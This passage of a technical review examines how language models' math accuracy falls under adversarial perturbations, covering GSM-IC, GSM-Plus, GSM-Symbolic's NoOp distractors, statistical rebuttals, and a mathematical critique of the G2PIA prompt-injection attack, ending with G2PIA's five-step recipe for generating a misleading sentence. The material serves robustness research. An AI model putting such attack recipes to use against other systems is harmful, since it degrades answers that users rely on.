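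Zhu and colleagues report the performance drop rate, 1 − (accuracy after the attack ÷ accuracy before it). On the math problems, it averaged 49% for TextFooler and 42% for BERT-ATTACK, but only 13% to 18% for typos and appended text. ChatGPT's drop on math averaged 33% over all attacks, more than on any other task. GPT-4's averaged 2%, but they considered a direct attack on GPT-4 too expensive and gave it the instructions made to attack ChatGPT. Such instructions also transferred poorly between the other models, so the 2% may not mean that GPT-4 was robust. As in MathAttack, worked examples helped. When the instruction described the task, adding three examples cut the drop on math from 33% to 16%.

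These rates probably overstate the effect of the attacks. Each attack started from one of the three best-scoring instructions out of ten, so almost any rewording would have lowered the score a little. An altered instruction may also make a model misunderstand what to do with a problem it could otherwise solve.

### Adding one irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a benchmark built from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of the paper's prompting methods had solved. Each altered problem keeps the original wording and adds one irrelevant sentence just before the question.

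The distractors come from templates such as "The shoe size of [ROLE] is [NUMBER]" and vary in three ways. The sentence may or may not fit the problem's topic. The person may be linked to a character in the problem, like "Jeanne's neighbor", or be a stranger. The number may be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. Combining these variations produced 58,052 altered problems. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the solution unchanged.

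The distractor sentences didn't have to be plausible. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The distractor, which doesn't change the answer, is that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. He would have been 12 then, and 14 when Claire was born.

The main model tested was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. In one problem it got wrong, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the distractor is a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months. The model had correctly calculated that Maria spends $48 a year on soap, but with the distractor it did not divide the 12 months by two and answered $96.

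Shi and colleagues also found that the model solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. The sample had about forty versions of each problem, so this is roughly the attacked accuracy for an attacker with forty tries. The attack success rate in the same experiment is about 24% if each version counts separately and 94% if one failure among the forty is enough.

Unlike MathAttack, GSM-IC has a built-in control for the effect of changing the text at all, because every altered problem contains an extra sentence. Accuracy was 80.7% when that sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on the problem's topic, so its content mattered. Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" and a short description of the task to the prompt raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 sampled solutions raised it to 88.1%.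 At least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later benchmark that generates whole problems from graphs of quantities, which gives precise control over the distractors.

### A catalogue of eight changes

In *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) made eight variants of each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, or 10,552 in all. In their example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18.

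| Change | Variant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 20 eggs, five eaten, six for baking, $3 each | $27 |
| More digits | 1,600 eggs, 400 for baking | $2,394 |
| Fractions and decimals | ¼ egg eaten, $2.50 each | $29.375 |
| Added operation | Two more eggs go into a hair mask | $14 |
| Reversed question | She earns $18; what does an egg cost? | $2 |
| Rephrasing | The same facts in other words | $18 |
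| Distractor | A parrot gets two eggs, and a neighbour replaces them | $18 |
| Missing fact | The text omits the number of eggs laid | None |

Only the rephrasing and the distractor preserve the answer. The distractor is milder than those in GSM-IC, because a model that uses both parts of it subtracts two eggs, adds two, and still gets $18. When a fact is missing, the model should point out that the problem can't be solved.

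GPT-4 wrote the variants and proposed answers, and human annotators revised 18.85% of its output. Some of GPT-4's distractors had changed the correct answer, and some of its proposed answers were wrong. For a tenth of the variants, at least three annotators worked independently, and they agreed 90% of the time.

GPT-4 scored 93.25% on the original problems and 85.58% on the variants. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 73.62% to 61.19%, and the open model LLaMA-2-70B from 56.71% to 40.04%. Li and colleagues also report how often a model solved both a problem and its variant. GPT-4 did so in 81.54% of pairs, so it went from right to wrong in 11.71% (93.25 − 81.54) and from wrong to right in 4.04% (85.58 − 81.54). Its net loss of 7.67 points is about a third smaller than the share of pairs in which it went from right to wrong.

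The human scores used for comparison are inconsistent. Educated annotators reportedly solved 96.77% of the originals, 98.75% of the variants, and both problems in 92.11% of pairs. If the first two figures cover the same pairs, the third must be at least 96.77 + 98.75 − 100 = 95.52%.

Models did worst with missing facts, changed operations and distractors, and did better with new numbers and rephrasing. The overall drop in accuracy reflects both sensitivity to wording and the greater difficulty of some variants. Li and colleagues consider the variants no harder than the originals, but an added operation gives a model one more step to get wrong, and 1,600 − 400 is a different test of arithmetic from 16 − 4. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) translated the catalogue into Bangla and tested six open models on it.

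### From numbers to variables

A program that encodes how a problem's answer depends on its numbers can change the numbers and compute the new answer, so no person has to solve each variant. *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* (2024) does this with abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of a formula. In the tree for Janet's eggs, the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2 are the leaves, and each branching point is a subtraction or a multiplication. The program can replace the leaves and recompute the results up to the top. It can also check the intermediate results and reject, for example, a version in which Janet uses more eggs than she has. The method edits only the numbers, but it is still an attack, because it was meant for teachers who want homework that students can solve but language models can't.

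Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used templates to build a general test. A short problem shows how they work:

Mary buys 4 boxes of 6 pens. She keeps 3 pens and shares the rest equally among 7 friends. How many pens does each friend get?

The answer is (4 × 6 − 3) ÷ 7 = 3. To make a template, replace the name and the numbers with variables:

{name} buys {a} boxes of {b} pens. She keeps {c} pens and shares the rest equally among {d} friends. How many pens does each friend get?

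The template also needs ranges, conditions and a formula for the answer:

- a is between 2 and 9, b between 4 and 12, c between 1 and 9, and d between 2 and 9
- a × b is greater than c, so that some pens are left
- a × b − c is divisible by d, so that nobody gets part of a pen
- answer = (a × b − c) ÷ d

Suppose the program draws the name Nora and the values a = 5, b = 8, c = 4 and d = 9. Each friend gets (40 − 4) ÷ 9 = 4 pens. If it draws Ines, a = 7, b = 9, c = 3 and d = 6, each friend gets (63 − 3) ÷ 6 = 10. If the first draw had c = 5, the program would discard it, because 40 − 5 = 35, which isn't divisible by 9.

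A NoOp sentence (from "no operation") is a distractor that seems relevant but requires no calculation. If Ines's problem also included the sentence "Six of the pens are slightly shorter than the others," the answer would still be 10, because the shorter pens still count. A model that subtracts those six pens gets 54 ÷ 6 = 9.

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each. These 5,000 problems form 50 test sets of 100. Automatic checks compared each template with its original, and the researchers read ten versions per template. They also rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved. Other sets add one or two clauses to the problems or insert a NoOp sentence. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The version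 with two added clauses lowers the rate again after 25 minutes and gives a discount on large bills.

These are some of the accuracies they report, in percent:

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
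| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper became known for its finding that adding NoOp sentences to problems lowered accuracy by "up to 65%". The largest drop was about 65 percentage points, for Phi-3-mini, which lost more than three quarters of its correct answers.

### The case for pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, with novelty meant to distinguish reasoning from repeating a memorised solution. They hypothesise that current language models don't reason in this sense but "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They accept that such replication goes beyond remembering words, because a model can also match a new problem to an abstract pattern of steps.

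GSM-Symbolic reports that models' scores vary between its 50 test sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, even though every set requires the same steps. Scores also tend to be lower on the new versions than on the original GSM8K problems, which could mean that the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing numbers lowers scores more than changing names. As clauses are added to the problems, accuracy falls faster and faster, and scores vary more.

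NoOp problems add a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a "discount" appears. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the added detail, didn't restore the models' accuracy, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

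### How much could be sampling error?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reply that much of this is what chance would produce. If a model solves each problem with probability p, its score on N problems has a standard deviation of

√(N × p × (1 − p))

For Phi-3-mini, with p = 0.807 and N = 100, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 problems. The reported standard deviation between the test sets is 2.9, which is lower, as expected, because some templates are easy for the model in every version and others are hard. Scores vary more on harder sets because p × (1 − p) grows as p falls towards one half.

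GSM-Symbolic doesn't explain why accuracy falls so quickly as clauses are added to a problem. Gemma2-9b-it lost 14% of its correct answers with the first added clause and 39% of the remainder with the second. These percentages would be equal if each clause brought the same risk of error. The second clause may be harder, and Mirzadeh and colleagues note that a clause may not correspond to exactly one reasoning step.

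The drop from the originals to the new versions has a different weakness, which is that a model's score on the originals rests on only 100 problems, compared with 5,000 for the new versions. If a model solves 85 of 100, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%, and Phi-3-mini's 80.7% on the new versions is within that range. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found no significant difference for 21 of them. (A significant difference here is one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.) Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. When the researchers compared groups of seven largely unrelated models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

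Two of the four significant results look like errors in the published table. Gemma-7b and its chat version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but the table lists both at exactly 25.6% on the new versions, with the same standard deviation. The Llama3-8b pair also shares a score, as do three other pairs. Someone probably copied results from one row to another. If so, only Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 would have credible significant drops.

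Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical method gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares each original problem with its own variants. This should detect smaller differences than treating originals and variants as unrelated sets. They found significant changes for 8 of the 20, including Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, before any correction for the number of models tested.

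Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed this in the one template that the paper prints in full, where the original problem had 62 toys and the template draws a number between 100 and 500. They estimated that on this template the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors. Its actual drop over all templates was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct the estimate was 0.8 points. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models, though it may still have been real but too small for the test to detect. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data, as Mirzadeh and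 colleagues had proposed.

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered whether arithmetic errors explained the drop in accuracy on the new versions of GSM8K problems. They extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight.

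In a later version of their paper, they concede that the drops aren't significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so any variation counts against a model. This changes their claim from models being less accurate to models being inconsistent. This standard is demanding, since the annotators in *GSM-Plus* missed about 3% of the original school problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn more generally that the usual error bars are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

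None of this explains the NoOp results. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on that set.

### Are the NoOp sentences really irrelevant?

Suppose the added sentence about Ines's pens had said that six were dried out. She probably wouldn't give dried-out pens to her friends, so 9 would be a sensible answer, even though the formula still gives 10. If many NoOp sentences are like this, the scores partly measure how a model interprets an unclear question.

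*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recreated Apple's NoOp problem set because Apple hadn't released it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 added a distractor to each of 1,000 template problems, using Apple's three published examples as a guide, and 945 of the results were usable. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 problems (12.4% of the usable set) whose distractors GPT-5.5 had labelled truly irrelevant.

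In a problem about a later total, the audit kept a remark that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February. It removed a remark that three of Qasim's baskets had been "reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes his score.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set, the drops were about as large as in Apple's paper, where GPT-4o had lost 32 points. On the 117 audited problems, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This result rules out a loss of 32 points, though 117 problems are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

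The audit is less certain than the scores because the two auditors often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%. The drops were indistinguishable from zero on this larger selection too, so the result doesn't depend on the stricter auditor. But some of the removed sentences seem harmless. One mentions that the items "were on sale for €12 each" last month, and most readers would still use today's price. The audit may therefore have removed distractors that a careful person would see through, along with the truly ambiguous ones. Nobody has reported how people do on the removed problems.

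One of Apple's own examples resembles that sentence. Liam buys school supplies, and the task is to work out what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and got $261.90. That answer is hard to defend as a reasonable reading, since the question is about what he should pay "now". The kiwi problem is also fairly clear, although, according to the post, a reader might wonder why anyone would mention the small kiwis unless they mattered.

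Apple's experiments provide some evidence that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. In one, the prompt included eight solved problems whose solutions ignored a NoOp sentence, which should have shown the model how to treat such sentences. Llama3-8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Clearly irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC, such as one about a stranger's shoe size, also lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002. Irrelevant text therefore caused errors in some of the earlier and smaller models. For GPT-4o, the audit suggests that most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that might have been relevant, but a direct test would need Apple's original items.

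## The 2024 attempt to derive the most misleading text from a formula

In *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to calculate what kind of text would mislead a model most. Their attack, G2PIA, adds one sentence to a question. The added sentences in GSM-IC and GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, came from templates or their builders' judgement. Zhang and colleagues argue that most black-box attacks rely on rules of thumb, and that nobody knows how these rules relate to the success rate. Some of the same researchers revised the theory in *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models*, presented at a European AI conference in October 2024.

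Both attacks are untargeted, despite their names. "Goal" and "target" refer to a mathematical quantity the attacker tries to maximise, not a wrong answer chosen beforehand.

### The objective

Both papers use embeddings like those in TextFooler, except that each vector, or list of numbers, represents a whole text instead of a single word. Let x be the embedding of the original question and z the embedding of the attack text. The model assigns each possible output y a probability of p(y|x) given the original question and p(y|z) given the attack text.

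Zhang and colleagues start from a simple observation. If the two sets of probabilities were identical, the most probable output would be the same too, so a different output requires different probabilities. They therefore look for the z that makes the probabilities differ most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y|x) × log(p(y|x) ÷ p(y|z))

The sum covers all possible outputs. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it grows as outputs that were likely for x become unlikely for z.

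A large divergence doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to 5, the correct answer to the problem about Jack's pens, and 1% to 8. If an attack changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.46, but 5 is still the most probable answer. If the model had started at 51% and 49%, a change to 49% and 51% would make 8 the most probable answer, with a divergence of only 0.0008. The divergence of whole output texts also rises if the model words the same solution differently.

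Later work from the same university addresses a related problem in image classifiers. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pseudo-attack" for a change that raises the model's loss but leaves its top answer the same.

### Why the divergence becomes a distance

To turn the divergence into a formula for z, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in the space of embeddings, centred on the embedding of the input. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the outputs spread in each direction. They also assume that changing the text moves the centre from x to z but leaves Σ the same.

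The Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart two points are relative to this spread. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations between them. In general, its square is

D² = (z − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − x)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. If there are two independent coordinates with variances 4 and 1, D² is (z₁ − x₁)² ÷ 4 + (z₂ − x₂)², so a change of 2 in the first coordinate counts as much as a change of 1 in the second. (Both papers call D² itself the Mahalanobis distance.)

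For an output y, the logarithm of the ratio between the two Gaussian densities is

½ (y − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − z) − ½ (y − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − x)

The factors in front of the two Gaussians cancel because they depend only on Σ. Writing y − z as (y − x) + (x − z) and multiplying out gives

(x − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − x) + ½ (x − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − z)

The KL divergence is the average of this expression over outputs drawn from the Gaussian around x. The average of y − x is zero, so the left-hand term disappears, leaving ½D², half the squared Mahalanobis distance. This part of the theorem is correct, and under its assumptions, maximising the divergence is the same as maximising the distance.

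### The assumptions

Under the Gaussian assumption, an answer is more probable the closer its embedding is to the question's. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that relevant answers tend to lie nearer to the question. For this to hold in arithmetic, the right answer would have to lie closer to the question than a wrong one that differs only in a number.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embeddings capture the numbers in financial statements. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the embedding of a statement that Alice owns 20% should be closer than that of a statement that she owns 5%. Across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing numbers, the right statement was closer only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. BERT-type models averaged 51%. The test shows that closeness between embeddings is a poor guide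 to which number is right, though it didn't involve math word problems or a chatbot's probabilities.

The Gaussian is also continuous, while a model chooses among separate texts. Zhang and colleagues start with a discrete version, in which only actual texts can be outputs, then replace it with the continuous one to make the calculation possible. Taken literally, the continuous version makes a repetition of the question the most probable output. It can also greatly overstate the divergence. Suppose only two answers are possible, with embeddings 0 and 1, and Σ is 1. If the question's embedding moves from 0.5 to 10.5, the discrete version gives a divergence of 4.3, but the continuous one gives ½ × 10² = 50.

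Both papers assume that texts and vectors correspond one to one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models, the type behind current chatbots, give different texts different internal representations. But most vectors don't belong to any text, so an attacker who has calculated the best z must still find a text whose embedding is close to it. A footnote in *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* also contradicts the one-to-one assumption by allowing slightly different texts to have the same embedding.

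The theorem also doesn't match the attack. It compares the model's outputs for the original question with its outputs for the attack text alone, but in G2PIA the model receives both texts together. A sentence about a cobbler, sent alone, would naturally lead to a different output from a question about his working week, but that doesn't imply that adding the sentence to the question will change the answer.

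Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't confirm whether their assumptions hold for a language model, since a black-box attacker doesn't know the model's form or parameters. They call the assumptions reasonable and say they allow the theory to guide the design of the attack. But the next steps in the derivation would be wrong even if all the assumptions held.

### From the greatest distance to the shortest vector

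Without a limit on z, the attacker could make the distance as large as desired by making z longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore require z to have length 1, arguing that the direction of an embedding matters more than its length. This leaves a well-defined problem, which they then rewrite twice. They treat the three versions as equivalent, but a single dimension, with x = 2 and a variance of 1, is enough to show that they aren't:

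| Problem | Problem when x = 2 and Σ = 1 | Solution | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise D² over vectors of length 1 | Maximise (z − 2)² for z = 1 or z = −1 | z = −1 | 9 |
| Maximise D² ÷ (length of z)² | Maximise (z − 2)² ÷ z² | None, since the ratio grows without limit as z approaches 0 | – |
| Minimise the length of z with D² at most 1 | Minimise z² with (z − 2)² at most 1 | z = 1 | 1 |

In this example, the last problem gives the unit vector nearest to x, although the attacker wanted the farthest one. If x has length 1, the result is z = 0, which has no direction.

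The rewriting uses a standard method that works when multiplying z by a number leaves the ratio unchanged, as with zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z ÷ (length of z)². Here x stays fixed when z changes length, so the ratio depends on the length of z as well as its direction.

The step from the ratio to the shortest vector contains another error. One can make a ratio large by keeping the numerator at 1 or more while making the denominator small, but the paper requires D² to be at most 1. Reversing the inequality wouldn't fix the argument, because in the example it would allow z = 0, where D² is 4.

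The failure isn't limited to one dimension. For the shortest-vector problem, Zhang and colleagues derive the solution

z = λ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ x

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that makes D² equal to 1. This does solve the shortest-vector problem when the origin is too far from x to be allowed. If the coordinates are independent and coordinate i has variance sᵢ, each zᵢ is λxᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + λ), which has the same sign as xᵢ.

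The original problem, maximising D² over vectors of length 1, has a different solution. *Sequential subspace methods on Stiefel manifold optimization* (2024) gives the general conditions for problems of this kind. Applied here, they lead to

zᵢ = −xᵢ ÷ (μsᵢ − 1)

where μ is large enough to make every denominator positive and gives z a length of 1. (There are exceptions when some coordinates of x are zero.) Each coordinate now has the opposite sign from that of x. The published formula therefore looks for the attack text on the wrong side of the embedding space.

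*Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* tests its program in two dimensions, with x = (3, 2). The test checks only that the program finds the shortest vector allowed, not that this vector solves the original problem. For variances of 4 and 1, the shortest vector is about (1.27, 1.49). When it is shortened to length 1, its squared distance from x is 2.9, close to the smallest possible value of 2.8. The unit vector that maximises the distance is about (−0.27, −0.96), with a squared distance of 11.5.

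The later conference version by Zhang and colleagues has the same theorem and the same rewriting.

### The rule that remains

An attacker who doesn't know Σ can't use the published solution. Zhang and colleagues instead require the cosine similarity between x and z to be close to a chosen value γ between 0 and 1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. The default γ is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

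The theory doesn't predict this value. If x and z both have length 1 and the variance is the same in every direction, D² is proportional to 1 − cosine. It rises steadily as the cosine falls from 1 to −1, and at 0.5 it is only a quarter of its maximum. In this case, the published formula gives a cosine of exactly 1 for any λ. Zhang and colleagues explicitly rule out that value because they take it to mean that the attack text is the original text. They argue that a cosine of 1 would require z to be an eigenvector of the matrix, but every vector is one when the variances are equal.

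They chose γ = 0.5 because, among the values they tried from 0.1 to 0.9, it gave the highest success rate against GPT-3.5. They take this as confirmation of their analysis, but a peak somewhere in the middle would be unsurprising even without the theory, because a sentence almost the same as the question adds little and an unrelated one is easy to ignore. The vectors that actually maximise the distance have negative cosines, and the test didn't include any.

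The only part of the theory that holds up is a heuristic that the added text should be related to the question but not too similar to it. This is plausible, since Shi and colleagues had already found with GSM-IC that sentences on a problem's topic caused more errors than off-topic ones. But the theory was meant to replace rules of thumb like this one.

### The version with Fisher information

*Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* drops the Gaussian assumption. It uses the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in x:

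F = average of g(y) g(y)ᵀ, where g(y) is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to x

The gradient lists how fast the logarithm of an output's probability changes with each coordinate of x, and the average weights each output by its probability. The theorem is that

KL ≈ ½ (z − x)ᵀ F (z − x)

The paper derives this formula by approximating log p(y|z) as the sum of a constant, a linear term in z − x, and a quadratic term. Averaging over the outputs eliminates the linear term, because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the quadratic term gives the formula. For the Gaussians of the earlier paper, F equals Σ⁻¹ and the approximation is exact, so the earlier theorem is a special case.

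The formula generally holds only for small changes, although the paper states it for any two distributions. In the example with two possible answers, a change of c from x = 0.5 gives an approximate divergence of c² ÷ 8. For c = 0.1, this is correct to within 0.1%. For c = 10, it gives 12.5, but the true value is 4.3.

*Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) states that the neglected terms grow with the cube of the change. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound for the error and measure it for image classifiers. When each pixel changed by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, the error for one network was about 0.0007. They compare this with the largest eigenvalue of F (0.77) rather than with the divergence, so the relative error isn't clear. Adding or replacing words isn't a comparably small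 step, and the distance between two opposite vectors of length 1 is 2.

A sound version of the idea already existed for images. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) limits the length of the change, z − x, instead of the length of z. When this limit is small, the approximation is justified, and the best change is along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, where the model is most sensitive. Both directions along this line give the same approximate divergence, so the attacker chooses the one that raises the model's loss. Zhao and colleagues calculate the gradients from the network itself, which a black-box attacker can't do. Wei and colleagues also fix the length of the change and call their version of the theorem a local approximation.

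*Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* keeps the limit on z, sets F equal to Σ⁻¹, and repeats the three problems, so the counterexample also applies to it.

### The search for z

Unlike G2PIA, the later method tries to calculate z. If Σ is known, the program factors it into L Lᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, and writes z as Lt + x. The condition that D² is at most 1 then becomes a simpler one, that t has a length of at most 1. The program starts from a random t and repeats two steps:

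1. Subtract α Lᵀ(Lt + x) from t, where α is the step size (0.05 in the experiments). This makes z shorter.
2. Divide t by its length.

This is a form of projected gradient descent, in which each step improves the objective and then, if the result falls outside the allowed region, moves it back. A t shorter than 1 is already inside the region and should stay unchanged. The paper's appendix correctly distinguishes the two cases, but its single formula rescales t in both.

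In the one-dimensional example, this error can prevent the program from finding the solution. Suppose t starts at 0.5. The gradient step lowers it to 0.375, and the rescaling raises it to 1. The next step lowers it to 0.85, and the rescaling raises it to 1 again. The program ends with z = 1 + 2 = 3, the longest vector allowed, instead of the shortest, z = 1. In two or more dimensions, t can usually move around the edge of the region to the right place, so the error matters less and the test with x = (3, 2) could succeed.

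The program is supposed to stop when Lᵀ(Lt + x) is close to zero. Since Lt + x is z, this happens only when z is close to zero. Otherwise, the program may find the right z early but keep running until it reaches the 1,000-round limit.

### Estimating the covariance

A black-box attacker doesn't know Σ either, so the method estimates it from N questions with embeddings xᵢ and attack vectors zᵢ. The paper first asks for the Σ and the zᵢ that together maximise the total squared distance. This problem has no solution, because the distances grow without limit as Σ shrinks. The method instead chooses the Σ that minimises

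Σᵢ [(zᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zᵢ − xᵢ) + log det Σ]

where Σᵢ means a sum over the questions and det Σ is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the overall spread. The added term keeps Σ from becoming too large. The solution is the average of the products of the changes:

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)(zᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀ

Every zᵢ starts as the average of all the question embeddings, so Σ starts as their ordinary covariance. The program then alternates between updating the zᵢ and updating Σ.

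The experiments use 300 questions from each data set, and each embedding has 768 coordinates. Each question adds at most one to the rank of the estimated covariance matrix Σ, so its rank is at most 300. Σ would need a rank of 768 to have an inverse, and without the inverse D² is undefined.

A generalised inverse makes the calculation possible by ignoring the missing directions, but the resulting distances are uninformative. Pires and Branco (2019) prove in *High dimensionality* that when a data set has at least as many coordinates as points, and no points are redundant, every point is at the same Mahalanobis distance from the average and any two points are equally far apart. At the start of the procedure, the distance therefore can't distinguish an unusual question from a typical one.

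The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, as in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020). *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* doesn't mention such a correction. It reports that Σ is a 300 × 300 matrix, which can't multiply a vector of 768 numbers. Perhaps the program calculated how the questions vary with one another rather than how the coordinates do.

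More questions would solve the rank problem but not a deeper problem with the alternation, which is that the update has to make Σ smaller. Each new zᵢ lies at a distance of 1 from xᵢ, measured with the current Σ. But when the changes from xᵢ to zᵢ are measured with their own covariance, their average squared distance equals the number of dimensions.

Suppose the questions are spread evenly in all directions around the origin in two dimensions, far enough away that z = 0 isn't allowed. If Σ starts with a variance of 1 in each direction, every zᵢ lies one unit closer to the origin than xᵢ. The new variance is ½, so the next zᵢ is only 0.71 units closer than xᵢ. Each later round halves the variance again, so the attack vectors move back towards the original questions. In 768 dimensions, a single round would reduce the variance from 1 to 1/768.

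The paper points out that each of the two steps is a convex problem, so any minimum it has is global. Convexity doesn't make the alternation converge to a useful result, because neither step maximises the distance between the attack text and the original. One step minimises the length of z, and the other minimises the distance plus a penalty. The alternation can settle only with all the changes along a single line or with no change at all. The program may stop before then, because it accepts a difference of 0.2 between successive estimates.

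The estimate also has little to do with F. The Fisher information matrix describes how the victim model's output probabilities respond to its input, but the procedure for estimating Σ uses only BERT embeddings of the questions and the attack vectors calculated from them. For the same questions and random starting points, it therefore gives the same Σ and attack vectors whether the victim is GPT-4 or the much weaker Llama-2-7b.

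## From the formula to an injected sentence: procedure and results

G2PIA builds its attack sentence from the problem's own words and uses the cosine rule only to check the result.

### How G2PIA makes its sentence

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a school problem. A cobbler can mend 3 pairs of shoes an hour. He works 8 hours a day from Monday to Thursday and from 8 to 11 a.m. on Friday. He can mend 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 pairs from Monday to Thursday and 3 × 3 = 9 on Friday, for a total of 105 in a week.

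The procedure has five steps:

1. A program finds the first subject, verb and object in the problem, such as "cobbler", "mend" and "shoes". Zhang and colleagues assume that the opening sentence usually sums up the rest.
2. The attacker keeps the subject and draws synonyms for the verb and object at random from WordNet. A synonym is acceptable if its distance from the original word (1 − the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings) is below a limit ε, normally 0.2.
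3. The attacker adds a random number between 10 and 100.
4. A helper model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a sentence from these four items. The attacker repeats the request until the cosine similarity between the sentence and the problem, as measured with BERT, is within 0.05 of 0.5.
5. The attacker puts the sentence at the end of the problem and gives the result to the victim model.

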